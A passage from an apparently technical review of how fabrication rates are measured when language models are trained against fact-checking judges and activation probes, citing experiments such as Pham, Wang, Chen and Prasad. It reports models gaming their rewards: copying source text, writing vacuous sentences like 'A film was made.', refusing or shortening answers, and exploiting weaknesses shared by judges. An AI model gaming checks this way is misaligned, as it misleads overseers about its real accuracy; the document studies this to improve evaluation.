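A frozen probe applies the same weights to all activations. Training changes those activations, sometimes for reasons unrelated to the probe, such as a new writing style. Suppose training adds the same vector v to the activations h for every claim. The probe's score, w·h + b, then changes by w·v for every claim. If w·v is negative, all the scores fall and fewer claims, true or false, cross the fixed threshold. The ranking of the claims stays the same, and so does the AUROC.

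If the shift lowers both s and f by six points, to 0.64 and 0.04, the probe reads 28% at an unchanged true rate of 40%. The judge still reads 42%, and the overstatement is ten points, the same as if the model had learned to disguise its fabrications. This error is easier to correct, because lowering the threshold would restore the probe. No threshold will help if the probe now scores fabrications and true claims alike.

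Drift is more confusing when the probe is the held-out measure. Suppose the developer trained against the judge and the true rate fell to 30%, but a shift in the other direction raised the probe's s and f to 0.76 and 0.16. The probe's reading would stay at its pre-training 34%. The corrected fall would be ten points on the judge and zero on the probe, so a real improvement would look like pure gaming.

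Prasad and colleagues avoided one source of drift by running the optimised model's text through a frozen copy of the base model and computing their probe rewards from that copy. *Drop the Act* (2026), which trains models to stop writing reasoning for show, checked that a frozen probe still ranked examples correctly after training, but this check would not detect a uniform shift in the probe's scores.

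### The model's doubts and its errors are different things

A probe may flag claims that the model has low confidence in, while a judge flags claims that the evidence does not support. Suppose a model makes 100 claims, of which 40 are false, and it has low confidence in 25 of the false ones. Suppose also that the probe flags exactly those 25 and the judge flags all 40. If training against the probe replaces ten of those 25 with true claims, the probe's count falls by 40%, from 25 to 15, and the judge's falls by 25%, from 40 to 30. Both counts are correct, but they measure different things.

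The usual correction makes the disagreement look like gaming. Before training, the probe detected 25 of the 40 false claims, a sensitivity of 0.625. Dividing its new reading of 15% by 0.625 gives 24%, a fall of 16 points, compared with 10 for the judge. The six-point overstatement is the same as in the mixed case above. The probe's sensitivity did fall, to 15 out of 30, but only because training removed falsehoods it could detect and left the others. This still meets the wider definition of proxy gaming, even though the model has not learned to hide anything.

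When a model is trained against the judge, the measured overstatement can be entirely a false alarm. If the model corrects ten falsehoods that it had been sure of, the judge's count falls from 40 to 30 while the probe's stays at 25. The measured overstatement is then ten points, even though the judge's count is accurate.

There is good evidence that probes have this blind spot. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, had two models complete 12,293 factual sentences. They sorted the wrong answers by how much each depended on what the model had learned about the subject. They measured this by blocking information from the subject's name and recording how far the model's predictions shifted. "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago" is an error of association, because the model strongly links Obama with Chicago and wrongly uses that link to fill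 in his birthplace. An invented birthplace for somebody the model has learned nothing about is closer to a guess.

On Llama-3-8B, a probe distinguished guesses from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.93, but its AUROC for errors of association was only 0.69. On Mistral-7B, the figures were 0.92 and 0.63. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something it has learned, regardless of whether the result is true. They tested short completions rather than long answers, so the difference may be less clear in ordinary use.

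Errors of association made up about 30% of Llama's errors about the most popular group of subjects, but only about 1% for the least popular. An evaluator could therefore compare the judge and the probe separately on famous and obscure subjects. If they disagree mainly about famous ones, this explanation becomes more likely than gaming.

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, give reason to worry that a probe may detect something that merely accompanies errors, so that training could change the thing it detects without fixing the errors. On trivia questions, the probability that Qwen2.5-7B assigned to its own answer predicted errors better than a probe did, with an AUROC of 0.75 against 0.67. The researchers also pushed the activations of seven models along the direction that the probe had found, at six different strengths. No wrong answer became right, though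 a different intervention might have worked.

Judges have a similar problem, because they check whether the evidence they retrieve supports a claim rather than whether the claim is true. When Amatya and colleagues rechecked claims in biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about twenty points for every method that wrote long answers.

### Instruments that share mistakes

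Agreement between a judge and a probe is reassuring only if they tend to make different mistakes. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* says of diagnostic tests that assuming independent errors is reasonable only when the tests detect different biological signs, such as visible tissue damage and genetic material found by PCR. A judge and a probe seem to meet this standard unless the probe was trained on that judge's labels.

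Shared errors can make a test look much better than it is. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an example in which a new test catches 80% of infections and the reference test catches 50%. Comparing the new test with the reference gives the correct figure of 80% if their errors are independent, but 96% if their results have a correlation of 0.4 among infected people. Statistical correction may not help, since *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* found that all the methods it tried performed poorly when the two tests' errors were correlated.

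In the running example, suppose the model learns to write fabrications that both instruments tend to miss. The probe's sensitivity falls to 0.55 and the judge's falls from 0.90 to 0.70, while the true rate stays at 40%. The probe then reads 28% and the judge 34%, the same readings they would give if the true rate had fallen by ten points. The overstatement comes out as zero even though the true rate has not improved. Disagreement is more informative, because if two instruments tend to miss the same fabrications and still report different falls, the overstatement probably understates the gaming.

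Prasad and colleagues' results are open to this doubt. Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the labels for their probes, and a pipeline with the same prompts and tools graded the final model. They acknowledge that most of the labels are therefore "internally consistent by construction", and they audited a sample by hand. According to the grading pipeline, the trained model's unaided answers contained 10% fewer fabrications than the base model's.

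Switching to a judge from another company may help less than one would expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, which is close to what a fact-checking judge does with a claim and its evidence. The majority verdict of 100 people served as the correct answer. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is

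n = k/(1 + (k − 1)φ)

where φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a φ of 0.39, n is about 2.2. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced less than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. That is respectable, but far from the near certainty that nine independent votes would give.

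Mahmoud and colleagues also found that their weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, wrongly credited about seven times as many checklist items as their strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, but the two made a nearly identical mix of mistakes. A common mistake was accepting an answer that met only one of two requirements.

Two judges can also agree because they follow the same instructions. After medical training with the stronger judge, the panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts with the checklists. Without them, the panel preferred the base model's answers on 78.4% of prompts and rated the trained model 0.85 points lower for factual correctness on a seven-point scale. About 90% of the checklist weight rewarded including something, and very little penalised getting it wrong. A held-out judge with the same checklist would also have reported an improvement, so a new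 judge needs its own definition of a good answer as well as its own model weights.

### When the model says less

A fall in the fabrication rate can be real and still hide a drop in the number of true claims. Suppose the base model makes 100 claims in a set of answers, 40 of them false, and the optimised model makes 50, with 15 false. The true fabrication rate falls from 40% to 30%. If the instruments' error rates do not change, the probe gives 28% and the judge 34%, and the overstatement is zero. But neither rate shows that the number of true claims has fallen from 60 to 35.

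The model has dropped 25 false claims and 25 true ones. That trade may be good for medical advice but bad for a reading list, so the evaluator should report both counts. Multiplying the number of claims by one minus the corrected fabrication rate estimates the number of true ones. Prasad and colleagues used a simpler check, counting claims, and found 63.4 per answer after training and 63.6 before. A method can have high precision and still make few true claims. Among the methods that Amatya and colleagues compared, the one with the highest precision on biographies averaged only 0.4 supported claims per answer.

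A model can also lower its rate of false claims by saying more. If 40 of its 100 claims are false and it adds 60 safe, obviously true ones, the rate falls from 40% to 25%, but the reader still sees 40 false claims. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) cite "The song was released", an answer to a question about a song, as an example of a sentence that needs no evidence to pass.

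Pham and colleagues trained models to answer questions from supplied passages, and found that copying from the passages was the simplest way to earn a high score. In one set of labels, people marked 1.9% of copied sentences as unsupported, compared with 12.2% of sentences the models wrote themselves. Two held-out checkers showed the same gap almost everywhere. None of these measures was wrong, so adding another would not have exposed the problem.

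They therefore reported the error rate for sentences the model had written itself alongside the number of those sentences per answer that a held-out checker found supported. This number falls when a model just writes less or copies more. They also counted unsupported sentences per answer, to check that the error rate hadn't fallen only because the model had added supported ones. With a new training method that gave no credit for copied or empty sentences, the supported count rose in all 20 combinations of model and dataset, and the unsupported count fell in 16.

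## Experiments that train models against a judge or fact checker

Pham and colleagues had seen a model get an almost perfect factuality score while its answers got worse, so they measured copying, length, refusals and correct answers alongside the score. With these measurements, their experiment shows unusually clearly how a model games a fact checker.

### A reward that pays for copying

Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a small fact-checking model, estimated the probability that the supplied passages supported each sentence of an answer. A sentence passed at 50% or more, and the reward, R, was the share of sentences that passed. Pham and colleagues called a sentence "copied" if at least half its words lay inside word-for-word matches of five or more words with the passages, and "authored" otherwise.

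Let s_c be the share of copied sentences that pass, s_a the share of authored sentences that pass, and ρ the share of sentences that are copied. (These are support rates, not sensitivities.) Copied sentences contribute ρs_c to the reward and authored ones (1 − ρ)s_a, so:

R = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

On ASQA, a set of factual questions that need long answers, the checker passed 95.8% of the sentences that Qwen3.5-9B copied and 84.7% of those it wrote itself. Raising the copied share by ten percentage points therefore adds about 1.1 points to the reward, even if the model's own sentences become no more reliable.

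The team then trained this model with GRPO and no penalties. The reward rose from 87.1 to 98.9. The share of words copied from the passages rose from 38.8% to 72.8%, and the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14. By the end, 81% of answers contained no authored sentence. Exact match, which checks for the known correct answers in the text, fell from 45.5 to 27.6.

Copying cannot explain the whole rise in the reward, because a fully copied answer would get a reward of only about 96 at the original pass rates. The rest of the rise probably came from shorter answers, since a model that gives only one short sentence can give the one most likely to pass.

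One of the held-out checkers, MiniCheck-Flan-T5, passed 82.5% of authored sentences before training and 96.1% afterwards. That 13.6-point gain is larger than the reward's 11.8-point gain, so a developer who compared the two would have seen no sign of gaming.

Llama-3.1-8B failed differently. Its reward rose from 87.3 to 99.8 while copying fell below 5%. Its answers averaged fewer than eight words, and one of its most frequent sentences was "A film was made." Pham and colleagues call such sentences vacuous, meaning that the question alone is enough for the checker to accept them. The held-out checker passed 99.8% of the trained model's authored sentences, but exact match fell from 35.2 to 0.5.

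### What happened when they penalised the shortcuts

The table shows Qwen3.5-9B's results on ASQA after several kinds of training. All figures are percentages except the number of words. The vacuous share is the percentage of accepted authored sentences that are vacuous.

| Training | Reward | Held-out checker | Words copied | Words per answer | Vacuous | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
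| None (base model) | 87.1 | 82.5 | 38.8 | 74 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 96.1 | 72.8 | 14 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 92.3 | 87.7 | 39.2 | 60 | 28.5 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| GRPO with a copy penalty | 92.0 | 94.3 | 11.8 | 37 | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.2 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 91.0 | 53.4 | 56 | 16.9 | 1.7 | 41.8 |
| DPO, pairs matched for copying | 90.4 | 85.8 | 44.9 | 60 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 43.8 |

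The KL penalty, the usual safeguard against drifting from the base model, held copying at its original level, but refusals more than doubled and the answers became shorter and emptier. Theory suggests that no setting of the penalty would fix this. The best policy under a KL penalty gives each answer y a probability proportional to

π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β)

where π₀(y) is the base model's probability of writing y and β is the strength of the penalty. At the β of 0.04 used here, an answer whose reward is 0.1 higher than another's becomes about 12 times as likely relative to it. A larger β reduces that factor for every answer that scores well, whether it scores well through accuracy or through copying.

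The copy penalty subtracted an amount from the reward in proportion to the share of copied words. Pham and colleagues set its size to match the gap s_c − s_a, so that a copied sentence would earn no more than an authored one. Copying fell to 11.8%, but the model now declined 64.5% of the questions. A one-sentence refusal can still earn the full reward, because the checker only has to accept that sentence. According to a separate judge, the passages at least partly answered the question in 47% of the refusals under this penalty, across all models and question sets, compared with about 15% before training.

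DPO also increased copying, even when the team paired answers whose shares of copied text differed by at most two percentage points. Training the model to prefer the better-supported answer was apparently enough to make it use more of the passages' wording.

### Rewarding only the model's own sentences

Pham and colleagues' remedy, authored-sentence credit, gives a sentence credit only if it is authored, is not vacuous and passes the check against the passages. The size of the credit depends on the checker's probability p:

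credit = 1 − ln p / ln 0.5, for p above 0.5

A sentence at p = 0.5 therefore earns nothing, one at 0.9 earns 0.85, and one that the checker is certain about earns 1.

The method also compares sentences instead of whole answers. Suppose answers A and B each contain two good authored sentences, but A also has a copied sentence and B an unsupported one. Under the original reward, A scores 1 and B scores 2/3, so GRPO reinforces everything in A, including the copied sentence, and discourages everything in B, including its good sentences. Deleting B's unsupported sentence would raise its score to 1, so the model also learns to write less. Authored-sentence credit gives the four good sentences 1 each, if the checker rates them as certainly supported, and the other two 0. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation across all six gives each good sentence about +0.71, and the copied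 and unsupported ones −1.41 each.

The team tested the result with several evaluators that had not supplied the reward. With Gemma-4-31B, a judge from a different model family, the measured error rate of authored sentences fell by a median of 38% across 20 combinations of model and question set. One held-out checker passed a larger share of authored sentences than before in all 20 combinations, and the other did so in 19.

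Human annotators confirmed the direction of the change. For each of 250 open-ended questions, they labelled one random authored sentence from the base Llama-3.1-8B and one from the trained version, without knowing which was which. They found 33.2% of the base model's sentences unsupported and 24.8% of the trained model's. The p-value of 0.01 implies that the 95% interval for this fall is very roughly 2 to 15 points. When Gemma was the judge, the error rate for the same model and question set fell from 27.9% to 17.4%, which is slightly more than the human estimate but well within that interval.

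This method raised the original reward, averaged over the 20 combinations, from 83.5 to 90.6, while GRPO with a KL penalty raised it to 92.7. A developer choosing between them by reward would have picked the model that wrote less supported material of its own and refused more often.

Authored-sentence credit gives no reward for declining, so the trained model attempts many questions that the passages cannot answer. On 181 questions where the base model had rightly declined, the judge usually preferred the refusal to the trained model's response. A close paraphrase also counts as authored, though the trained model wrote fewer near-copies than the base model in 17 of the 20 combinations. The team trained each of the competing methods only once per model, so small differences between them may be due to chance.

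### Shorter answers and more refusals

Models also learn to write less even when they are penalised for it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, trained two small models, MiMo-7B and Qwen3-4B, to answer both from supplied documents and from memory. For long answers, the reward was 1 if a judge, GPT-OSS-120B, found every claim supported, and 0 otherwise. The judge then subtracted up to 0.2 for garbled or repetitive text and up to 0.2 for too little detail (low information density).

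The penalty for thin content, at most 0.2, was too small to make detail worthwhile. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being true, an answer with 14 claims is free of errors 49% of the time and earns 0.49 on average. An answer with five claims is free of errors 77% of the time, so it earns 0.57 on average even after the full penalty.

The table gives true and false claims per answer, calculated from the accuracy and claim counts that Wang and colleagues report. The results are from the version of training in which the judge also checked a summary of the model's reasoning. They adopted this version for their later experiments.

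| Test | Model | Share of claims true | True claims per answer | False claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Grounding (from a document) | MiMo-7B | 85.2% → 94.0% | 12.1 → 5.1 | 2.1 → 0.3 |
| FACTS Grounding (from a document) | Qwen3-4B | 83.6% → 93.1% | 7.1 → 3.9 | 1.4 → 0.3 |
| LongFact (from memory) | MiMo-7B | 84.7% → 91.2% | 19.7 → 14.5 | 3.6 → 1.4 |
| LongFact (from memory) | Qwen3-4B | 89.9% → 97.3% | 20.3 → 14.3 | 2.3 → 0.4 |
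| FActScore (biographies from memory) | MiMo-7B | 19.1% → 27.2% | 3.8 → 3.1 | 15.9 → 8.2 |
| FActScore (biographies from memory) | Qwen3-4B | 28.7% → 75.7% | 4.8 → 6.1 | 11.8 → 1.9 |

False claims became much rarer in every row. The training judge graded FACTS Grounding, but Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search graded the other two tests, so the improvement on those two doesn't depend on the training judge. True claims also became rarer in five of the six rows. On FACTS Grounding, MiMo's answers lost an average of seven true claims and fewer than two false ones. The exception was Qwen3-4B on biographies, but its true claims also fell, from 4.8 to 2.7, in another version of training that ignored the model's reasoning.

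Refusals inflate one of the main results, the share of answers with no false claims, because Wang and colleagues count an answer with no claims as correct. For Qwen3-4B on biographies, this share rose from 5% to 44%. Human readers found that the trained model declined about 30% of these questions, so refusals could account for as many as 30 of the 44 percentage points.

For short questions, the reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer, so declining earns more on average whenever the model's chance of being right is below 10%. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, Qwen3-4B's wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 13.0%, while its correct answers fell from 2.7% to 1.8%. This is hardly gaming, since most people would rather hear "I don't know" than an answer with a 3% chance of being right. But the error rate alone would not show that the model did not answer more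 questions correctly than before.

The caution may also depend on the prompt. In a separate experiment, half of the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. Without that instruction in the test prompts, the model's accuracy on such questions dropped to zero. An evaluator who always includes the instruction could greatly overestimate how cautious the model will be in ordinary use.

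Wang and colleagues tried two other ways to restore detail. The first gave the model extra reward when a judge found its answer more informative than the original model's. This barely changed the number of claims, perhaps because the original answers contained so many errors that the judge preferred the shorter ones. The second increased the extra reward with the number of claims relative to the original answer. The answers got longer, but this version had the lowest accuracy on all three long-answer tests.

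### All-or-nothing and continuous rewards

Pham and colleagues started with a reward that gives partial credit, while Wang and colleagues gave credit only to answers without errors. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), by Chen, Asai and colleagues (a different team from the Chen and colleagues at Meta), compared these two kinds of reward directly. The binary reward was 1 if a verifier found no contradiction between an answer and a set of retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise. The continuous reward was VeriScore, the share of an answer's claims that the pages supported.

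Training Qwen3-8B with the binary reward reduced its measured fabrication rate on biographies from 76.2% to 45.8%, while training it with the continuous reward reduced the rate to 51.7%. The two rewards differed more in their effect on general usefulness. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4.1 compares answers to everyday requests, the model's score fell from 54.7 to 53.9 with the binary reward (−1.4%) and to 42.2 with the continuous one (−22.8%).

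A model can raise a continuous reward by padding its answer with safe, obviously true claims, but a binary reward stays at 0 until the false claims are gone. Chen, Asai and colleagues found that the model trained on VeriScore tended to produce irrelevant facts and vague, trivially true statements. Amatya and colleagues re-ran five factuality methods and also found some rewards that gave credit for length, format or brevity.

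However, a binary reward does not stop a model from leaving things out, since an answer that asserts nothing contains no contradictions. In one comparison, Chen, Asai and colleagues found that with a KL coefficient of 0.001 the model wrote very short, uninformative answers and its AlpacaEval score fell, which did not happen at 0.003. The binary reward therefore still needed a suitable KL penalty, whereas Wang and colleagues had removed the KL penalty from their own training.

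In the main experiment, the number of claims per answer on biographies fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed, going from 8.8 to 8.6. The trained model therefore made about 16 fewer false claims per answer. It was also selective in which short questions it declined. On PopQA, a set of questions about more and less famous subjects, it declined 55% of the time, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22% to 40%. When the prompt required an answer, accuracy was about the same as before training, so the model had not forgotten what it knew.

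The reliability of this comparison depends on which measures were held out. Qwen3-32B supplied the verdicts during training, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini extracted and checked the claims during evaluation, using different evidence. For the binary reward, the standard also changed from "nothing contradicts this answer" to "something supports this claim". These differences make the evaluation a reasonably independent test. The continuous reward and the evaluation shared a prompt for extracting claims, which if anything should have helped the continuous reward, but it still came second.

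AlpacaEval was not held out in the same way. The team stopped training if any of ten usefulness benchmarks, including AlpacaEval, fell by more than 10%, so these scores influenced which version of the model they reported. The model trained with the continuous reward still exceeded that limit. It also trained for only about 1,000 steps, while most runs lasted 2,000. The usefulness gap is too large to dismiss, but its exact size depends partly on the stopping rule and the length of training.

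A later attempt to use both rewards was less encouraging. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, ran them as baselines for a method of their own, on five sets of long-answer questions. They scored answers with F1, which combines precision P with a measure of quantity Q:

F1 = 2PQ/(P + Q), where Q = min(S/K, 1)

Here S is the number of supported claims and K is the number that a good answer should contain. Suppose K is 20. An answer with 12 supported claims out of 20 has P = 0.6 and Q = 0.6, so its F1 is 0.6. An answer with 9 supported claims out of 10 has P = 0.9 and Q = 0.45, so its F1 is also 0.6. A model that becomes more precise by leaving out true claims may therefore not improve its F1.

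Qwen3-8B scored 65.6 before training, 65.2 with the continuous reward and 65.8 with the binary one. On biographies, where Chen, Asai and colleagues had found a large improvement, the score moved from 39.9 to about 40.0 with either reward. The choice of F1 does not explain this, because F1 would have risen if precision had risen sharply and the number of correct claims had stayed the same. Either training removed fewer false claims this time, or it also removed more true ones.

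Llama-3.1-8B did improve, from 61.5 to about 68 with both rewards. Luo and colleagues' results suggest that the benefit of a binary reward depends on the model and the training settings. They do not refute the original finding, because teams tend to tune their own method more carefully than its rivals. Wang and colleagues also tried a continuous version of their reward, which gave slightly better accuracy per claim than the binary one.

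### When a stronger judge is fooled too

Training against a more capable judge often helps guard against proxy gaming. When Mahmoud and colleagues used the stronger of their two training judges, its scores stayed close to those of their held-out panel throughout training. But scores can also stay close because the model has found a way to fool both the training judge and the panel.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a case of proxy gaming while studying general answer quality, not factuality. They trained small Qwen3 judges to reproduce the grades that a larger judge, gpt-oss-120b, had given a set of answers. Some of the small judges wrote out their reasoning before grading and some did not. The team then trained language models against the small judges and had the large judge score the models' answers to new prompts.

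Models trained against the non-reasoning judges followed the usual overoptimisation curve, and their scores from the large judge eventually fell. Models trained against the reasoning judges also earned high scores from the large judge, which would normally be good evidence of improvement. One of them, based on Llama-3.1-8B, also ranked above far more capable models on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, it won about 90% of comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

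When Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that the model had learned to exploit weaknesses the judges shared and had not become better at the task. The judges were not very independent, since the small ones had learned from the large one's written reasoning, and both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 come from OpenAI. But many developers would accept a stronger judge and a public benchmark as a thorough check, and both gave misleading results here.

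A fact checker that must find evidence for each claim may be harder to fool than a judge that gives an overall impression. But agreement between language-model judges is weak evidence until somebody has read a sample of the answers. There is good reason to read them when an 8-billion-parameter model suddenly outranks much larger ones.

The team also could not have predicted the difference by testing the judges in advance. After fine-tuning, reasoning and non-reasoning judges agreed with the large judge to a fairly similar degree on a fixed set of answers, but they had very different effects once a model was trained against them. A fixed test set contains few of the unusual answers that a model produces when it is being trained to raise its score.

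### Rewarding references that exist

It is easier to check whether a reference exists than whether a claim is true, because scholarly databases can usually settle the first question. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) gives some reason to think that ordinary training encourages invented references. Across twelve versions of open-weight models, asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in models that had gone through post-training (the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant), but not in the base models. A simple scorer based only on surface features of the citations rated the post-trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, largely because they contained more citations. But Naboulsi did not vary the reward during training, and the models may just have been following the instruction to cite.

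A 2026 student project at Stanford did train on a citation reward. Goyal, in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on questions about COVID-19, using a program that looked up each reference in two scholarly databases, CrossRef and OpenAlex. The reward was

R = (N_real − 2N_fake)/N − 0.1u

where N is the number of references, N_real and N_fake are the numbers that the program accepted and rejected, and u is the share of sentences without a citation. An answer with no references scored −1.

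On 40 medical questions from another dataset, with four answers to each, the share of references that the program rejected fell from 85.5% to 76.7%. Goyal then checked for six signs of gaming:

- reusing the same references across different questions
- repeating a reference within an answer
- citation numbers that did not match the reference list
- cramming many citations into one sentence
- earning a positive reward by citing very little
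- gains concentrated in answers that were already good

Nothing got worse on the first four checks. On the fifth, the answers with positive rewards averaged 2.5 references before training and 7.5 afterwards, close to the average for all answers. Goyal treats this as some of the strongest evidence against gaming, but positive rewards were so rare that these averages come from about three answers before training and four afterwards. The sixth check is more convincing. The share of answers with the lowest possible reward, in which every reference was fake, fell from 39% to 28%.

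The model could have raised its average reward by citing nothing. Ignoring the small penalty for uncited sentences, an answer with no references scores −1, while an answer whose share of real references is v scores v − 2(1 − v), or 3v − 2. Citing references therefore scores better only when more than a third of them are real. Before training v was 14.5%, so the average answer scored about −1.56, and after training the average was still only −1.31. Even so, the number of references per answer rose slightly, from 7.2 to 7.7. GRPO can only reinforce behaviour that appears among the sampled answers, so a model that hardly ever omits its references may never learn to omit them.

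The verifier may also be a source of error. The share of references with a DOI, the identifier that links to a specific publication, fell from 54% to 14%. According to Goyal, the verifier penalised references whose DOI led to a different paper. If it also rejected real papers cited with the wrong DOI, leaving out the DOI would get these references accepted even if the model recalled no more papers than before. The false-positive rate f would then have fallen. None of the six checks covers this possibility. Rerunning the verifier on both models' references with the DOIs removed would show how large the effect is.

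The same program supplied the reward and measured the results, so there was no held-out measure. In a test on 47 references, it accepted no fake ones and rejected about 7.7% of real ones. Correcting for those error rates barely changes the result, giving a fall from about 84% to 75%. But judging from the figures, the test contained only about nine fake references, and a program that wrongly accepts a quarter of all fakes could accept none of them by luck.

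The sample of 40 questions is small, but results improved on 30 of them and got worse on ten. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance only about twice in a thousand tries. However, Goyal used the same questions to pick the best point in training, and the rate had risen again to 79.7% by the end of the longest run. A fresh set of questions might therefore show a smaller gain than 8.8 points. Goyal also did only one training run for each setting.

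The counts are less impressive than the rate. Across the 160 answers, the number of real references rose from 168 to 287, but the number of fake ones fell only from about 990 to 945.

The reward also did not check whether a reference was relevant. The trained model cited famous journals more often, which helped on common subjects. But when asked how cannabidiol affects liver enzymes, the original model cited a study of that question, while the trained model shifted towards better-known papers on cannabidiol for anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia.

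## Experiments that train models against a probe

A model can raise its score from a text judge only by writing something different. A probe reads activations, so the model could also raise its probe score by making the same fabrications but representing them in a way the probe no longer recognises. In 2026, one team used a probe as a reward and reduced fabrications in long factual answers, while another used a more accurate probe and made its model much worse at arithmetic.

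### A reward for correcting mistakes

Prasad and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained Google's open-weight model Gemma-3-12B-IT on LongFact++. This is the set of about 20,000 fact-heavy prompts that Obeso and colleagues wrote.

The first step was to collect labels. Gemma wrote four answers to each prompt, and Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted about five million checkable claims from them. Gemini then checked each claim twice with web search, and any claim with two different verdicts was labelled "insufficient information". In total, 65.5% of the claims were labelled supported, 22.9% unsupported and 11.6% insufficient information.

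With these labels, and Gemini's grades for a large set of attempted corrections, the team trained four probes on Gemma's activations:

- The localisation probe finds where each checkable claim starts and ends.
- The classification probe estimates the probability that the claim is fabricated. Its AUROC on validation data was 0.94.
- The correction probe estimates the probability that a proposed correction fixes the claim.
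- The retraction probe estimates the probability that a proposed retraction withdraws the right part of the claim.

In each training step, Gemma writes answers and the first two probes flag claims that have at least a 70% estimated chance of being fabricated. A separate prompt then asks Gemma to maintain, correct or retract a flagged claim. Gemma writes 32 responses, the correction or retraction probe scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Training ran for 360 steps.

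The probe's score was not the whole reward. The original Gemma also judged the form of each response. A garbled response earned −0.2 and a vague one earned 0. A well-formed correction earned the probe's probability p, kept between 0.1 and 0.95. A retraction earned 0.65 times p − λ, with p − λ kept within the same limits. The penalty λ changed as training went on:

new λ = old λ + 0.2(r − 0.4)

Here r is retractions as a share of all corrections and retractions. If 90% were retractions, λ would rise by 0.1 in one step and make retracting less rewarding. The team added this penalty because withdrawing a claim is easier than finding the right answer, and Gemma did favour retracting at first. In the first 60 steps, the share of detected fabrications it correctly retracted rose from 13% to 50%, while the share it fixed fell from 4% to under 3%. By step 360, it was fixing about 17% and correctly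 retracting 36%.

The correction and retraction probes read activations from a frozen copy of the original Gemma, so the same text always gets the same score. The model being trained therefore cannot raise its reward just by changing how it represents a text.

The model being trained can still raise its reward by finding words that the probes overrate. A frozen model with a probe attached scores text just as a reward model does, and freezing it does not prevent the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured.

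The reward also covered only the responses to flagged claims. Gemma earned nothing for making fewer fabrications in its original answers.

### What the 58% consists of

Prasad and colleagues report that their full system reduced fabrications by 58%. The system includes the trained model, probes that flag claims as it writes, and a selection step that generates 32 responses to each flagged claim and keeps one. The table shows how this reduction builds up, using averages calculated from the results in their appendix.

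| Stage | Fabrications per answer | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17.5 | 0 |
| Trained model alone | 15.8 | 10% |
| Trained model with corrections placed in the answer | 9.6 | 45% |
| The same, after subtracting fabrications that the corrections resolve | 7.4 | 58% |

The largest part, 35 points, comes from placing corrections and retractions in the answer while the model is still writing it. The model then continues from the corrected text, so it is less likely to build on the original mistake. The corrections may also make it more cautious. Much of this effect needs no training. Prasad and colleagues found that the untrained model produced about a quarter fewer fabrications when they gave it the same treatment. Its total reduction was 31%.

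Another 13 points come from corrections and retractions that deal with a fabrication directly, minus the true claims that they spoil.

Both of these parts disappear if the developer turns the probes off. Only the remaining 10% shows a change in what the model writes on its own. It corresponds to a fall in the fabrication rate from 27.6% (17.5 of 63.6 claims) to 24.9% (15.8 of 63.4). This drop of 2.7 percentage points is much smaller than the headline suggests.

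This improvement seems to be a side effect of learning to correct mistakes, since the reward never scored the original answers. For the same reason, training did not directly reward the model for disguising the fabrications in them.

Two other experiments suggest that the probe reward mattered. The team fine-tuned Gemma directly on the corrections and retractions collected for the probes, and its own fabrication rate did not change. In an earlier version of the project, they used Gemma's verdicts on its own corrections as the reward, and the model fabricated more. Neither experiment is a close comparison, because they evaluated the fine-tuned model on only one random seed and did not repeat the self-verdict experiment with the final method.

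### Checks for gaming

Prasad and colleagues confirmed that the trained model made about as many claims as before. They also had Gemini compare pairs of answers, one from the original model and one from the trained model, without revealing which was which. Gemini had web search and was instructed to consider accuracy, completeness, clarity and specificity. It chose the trained model's answer in 508 of 999 pairs (50.9%, with a 95% interval of about ±3 points), which is consistent with no preference. This suggests that the training did not noticeably damage the answers, but also that removing fewer than two fabrications from an answer with 63 claims makes little difference to a reader, even one looking for errors.

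Nine of ten standard benchmark scores stayed within about one point of the original. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2.

In the last check, the team used the correction and retraction probes to select among 32 responses, running the probes on either the frozen copy or the trained model. The selected responses properly dealt with about 55% of detected fabrications in both cases, as graded by Gemini. Prasad and colleagues conclude that the probes still rank responses the same way after training. But the test is not very sensitive. A single response from the trained model, with no selection, succeeded about 52% of the time, so even a probe that had stopped working might have scored within a few points of 55%.

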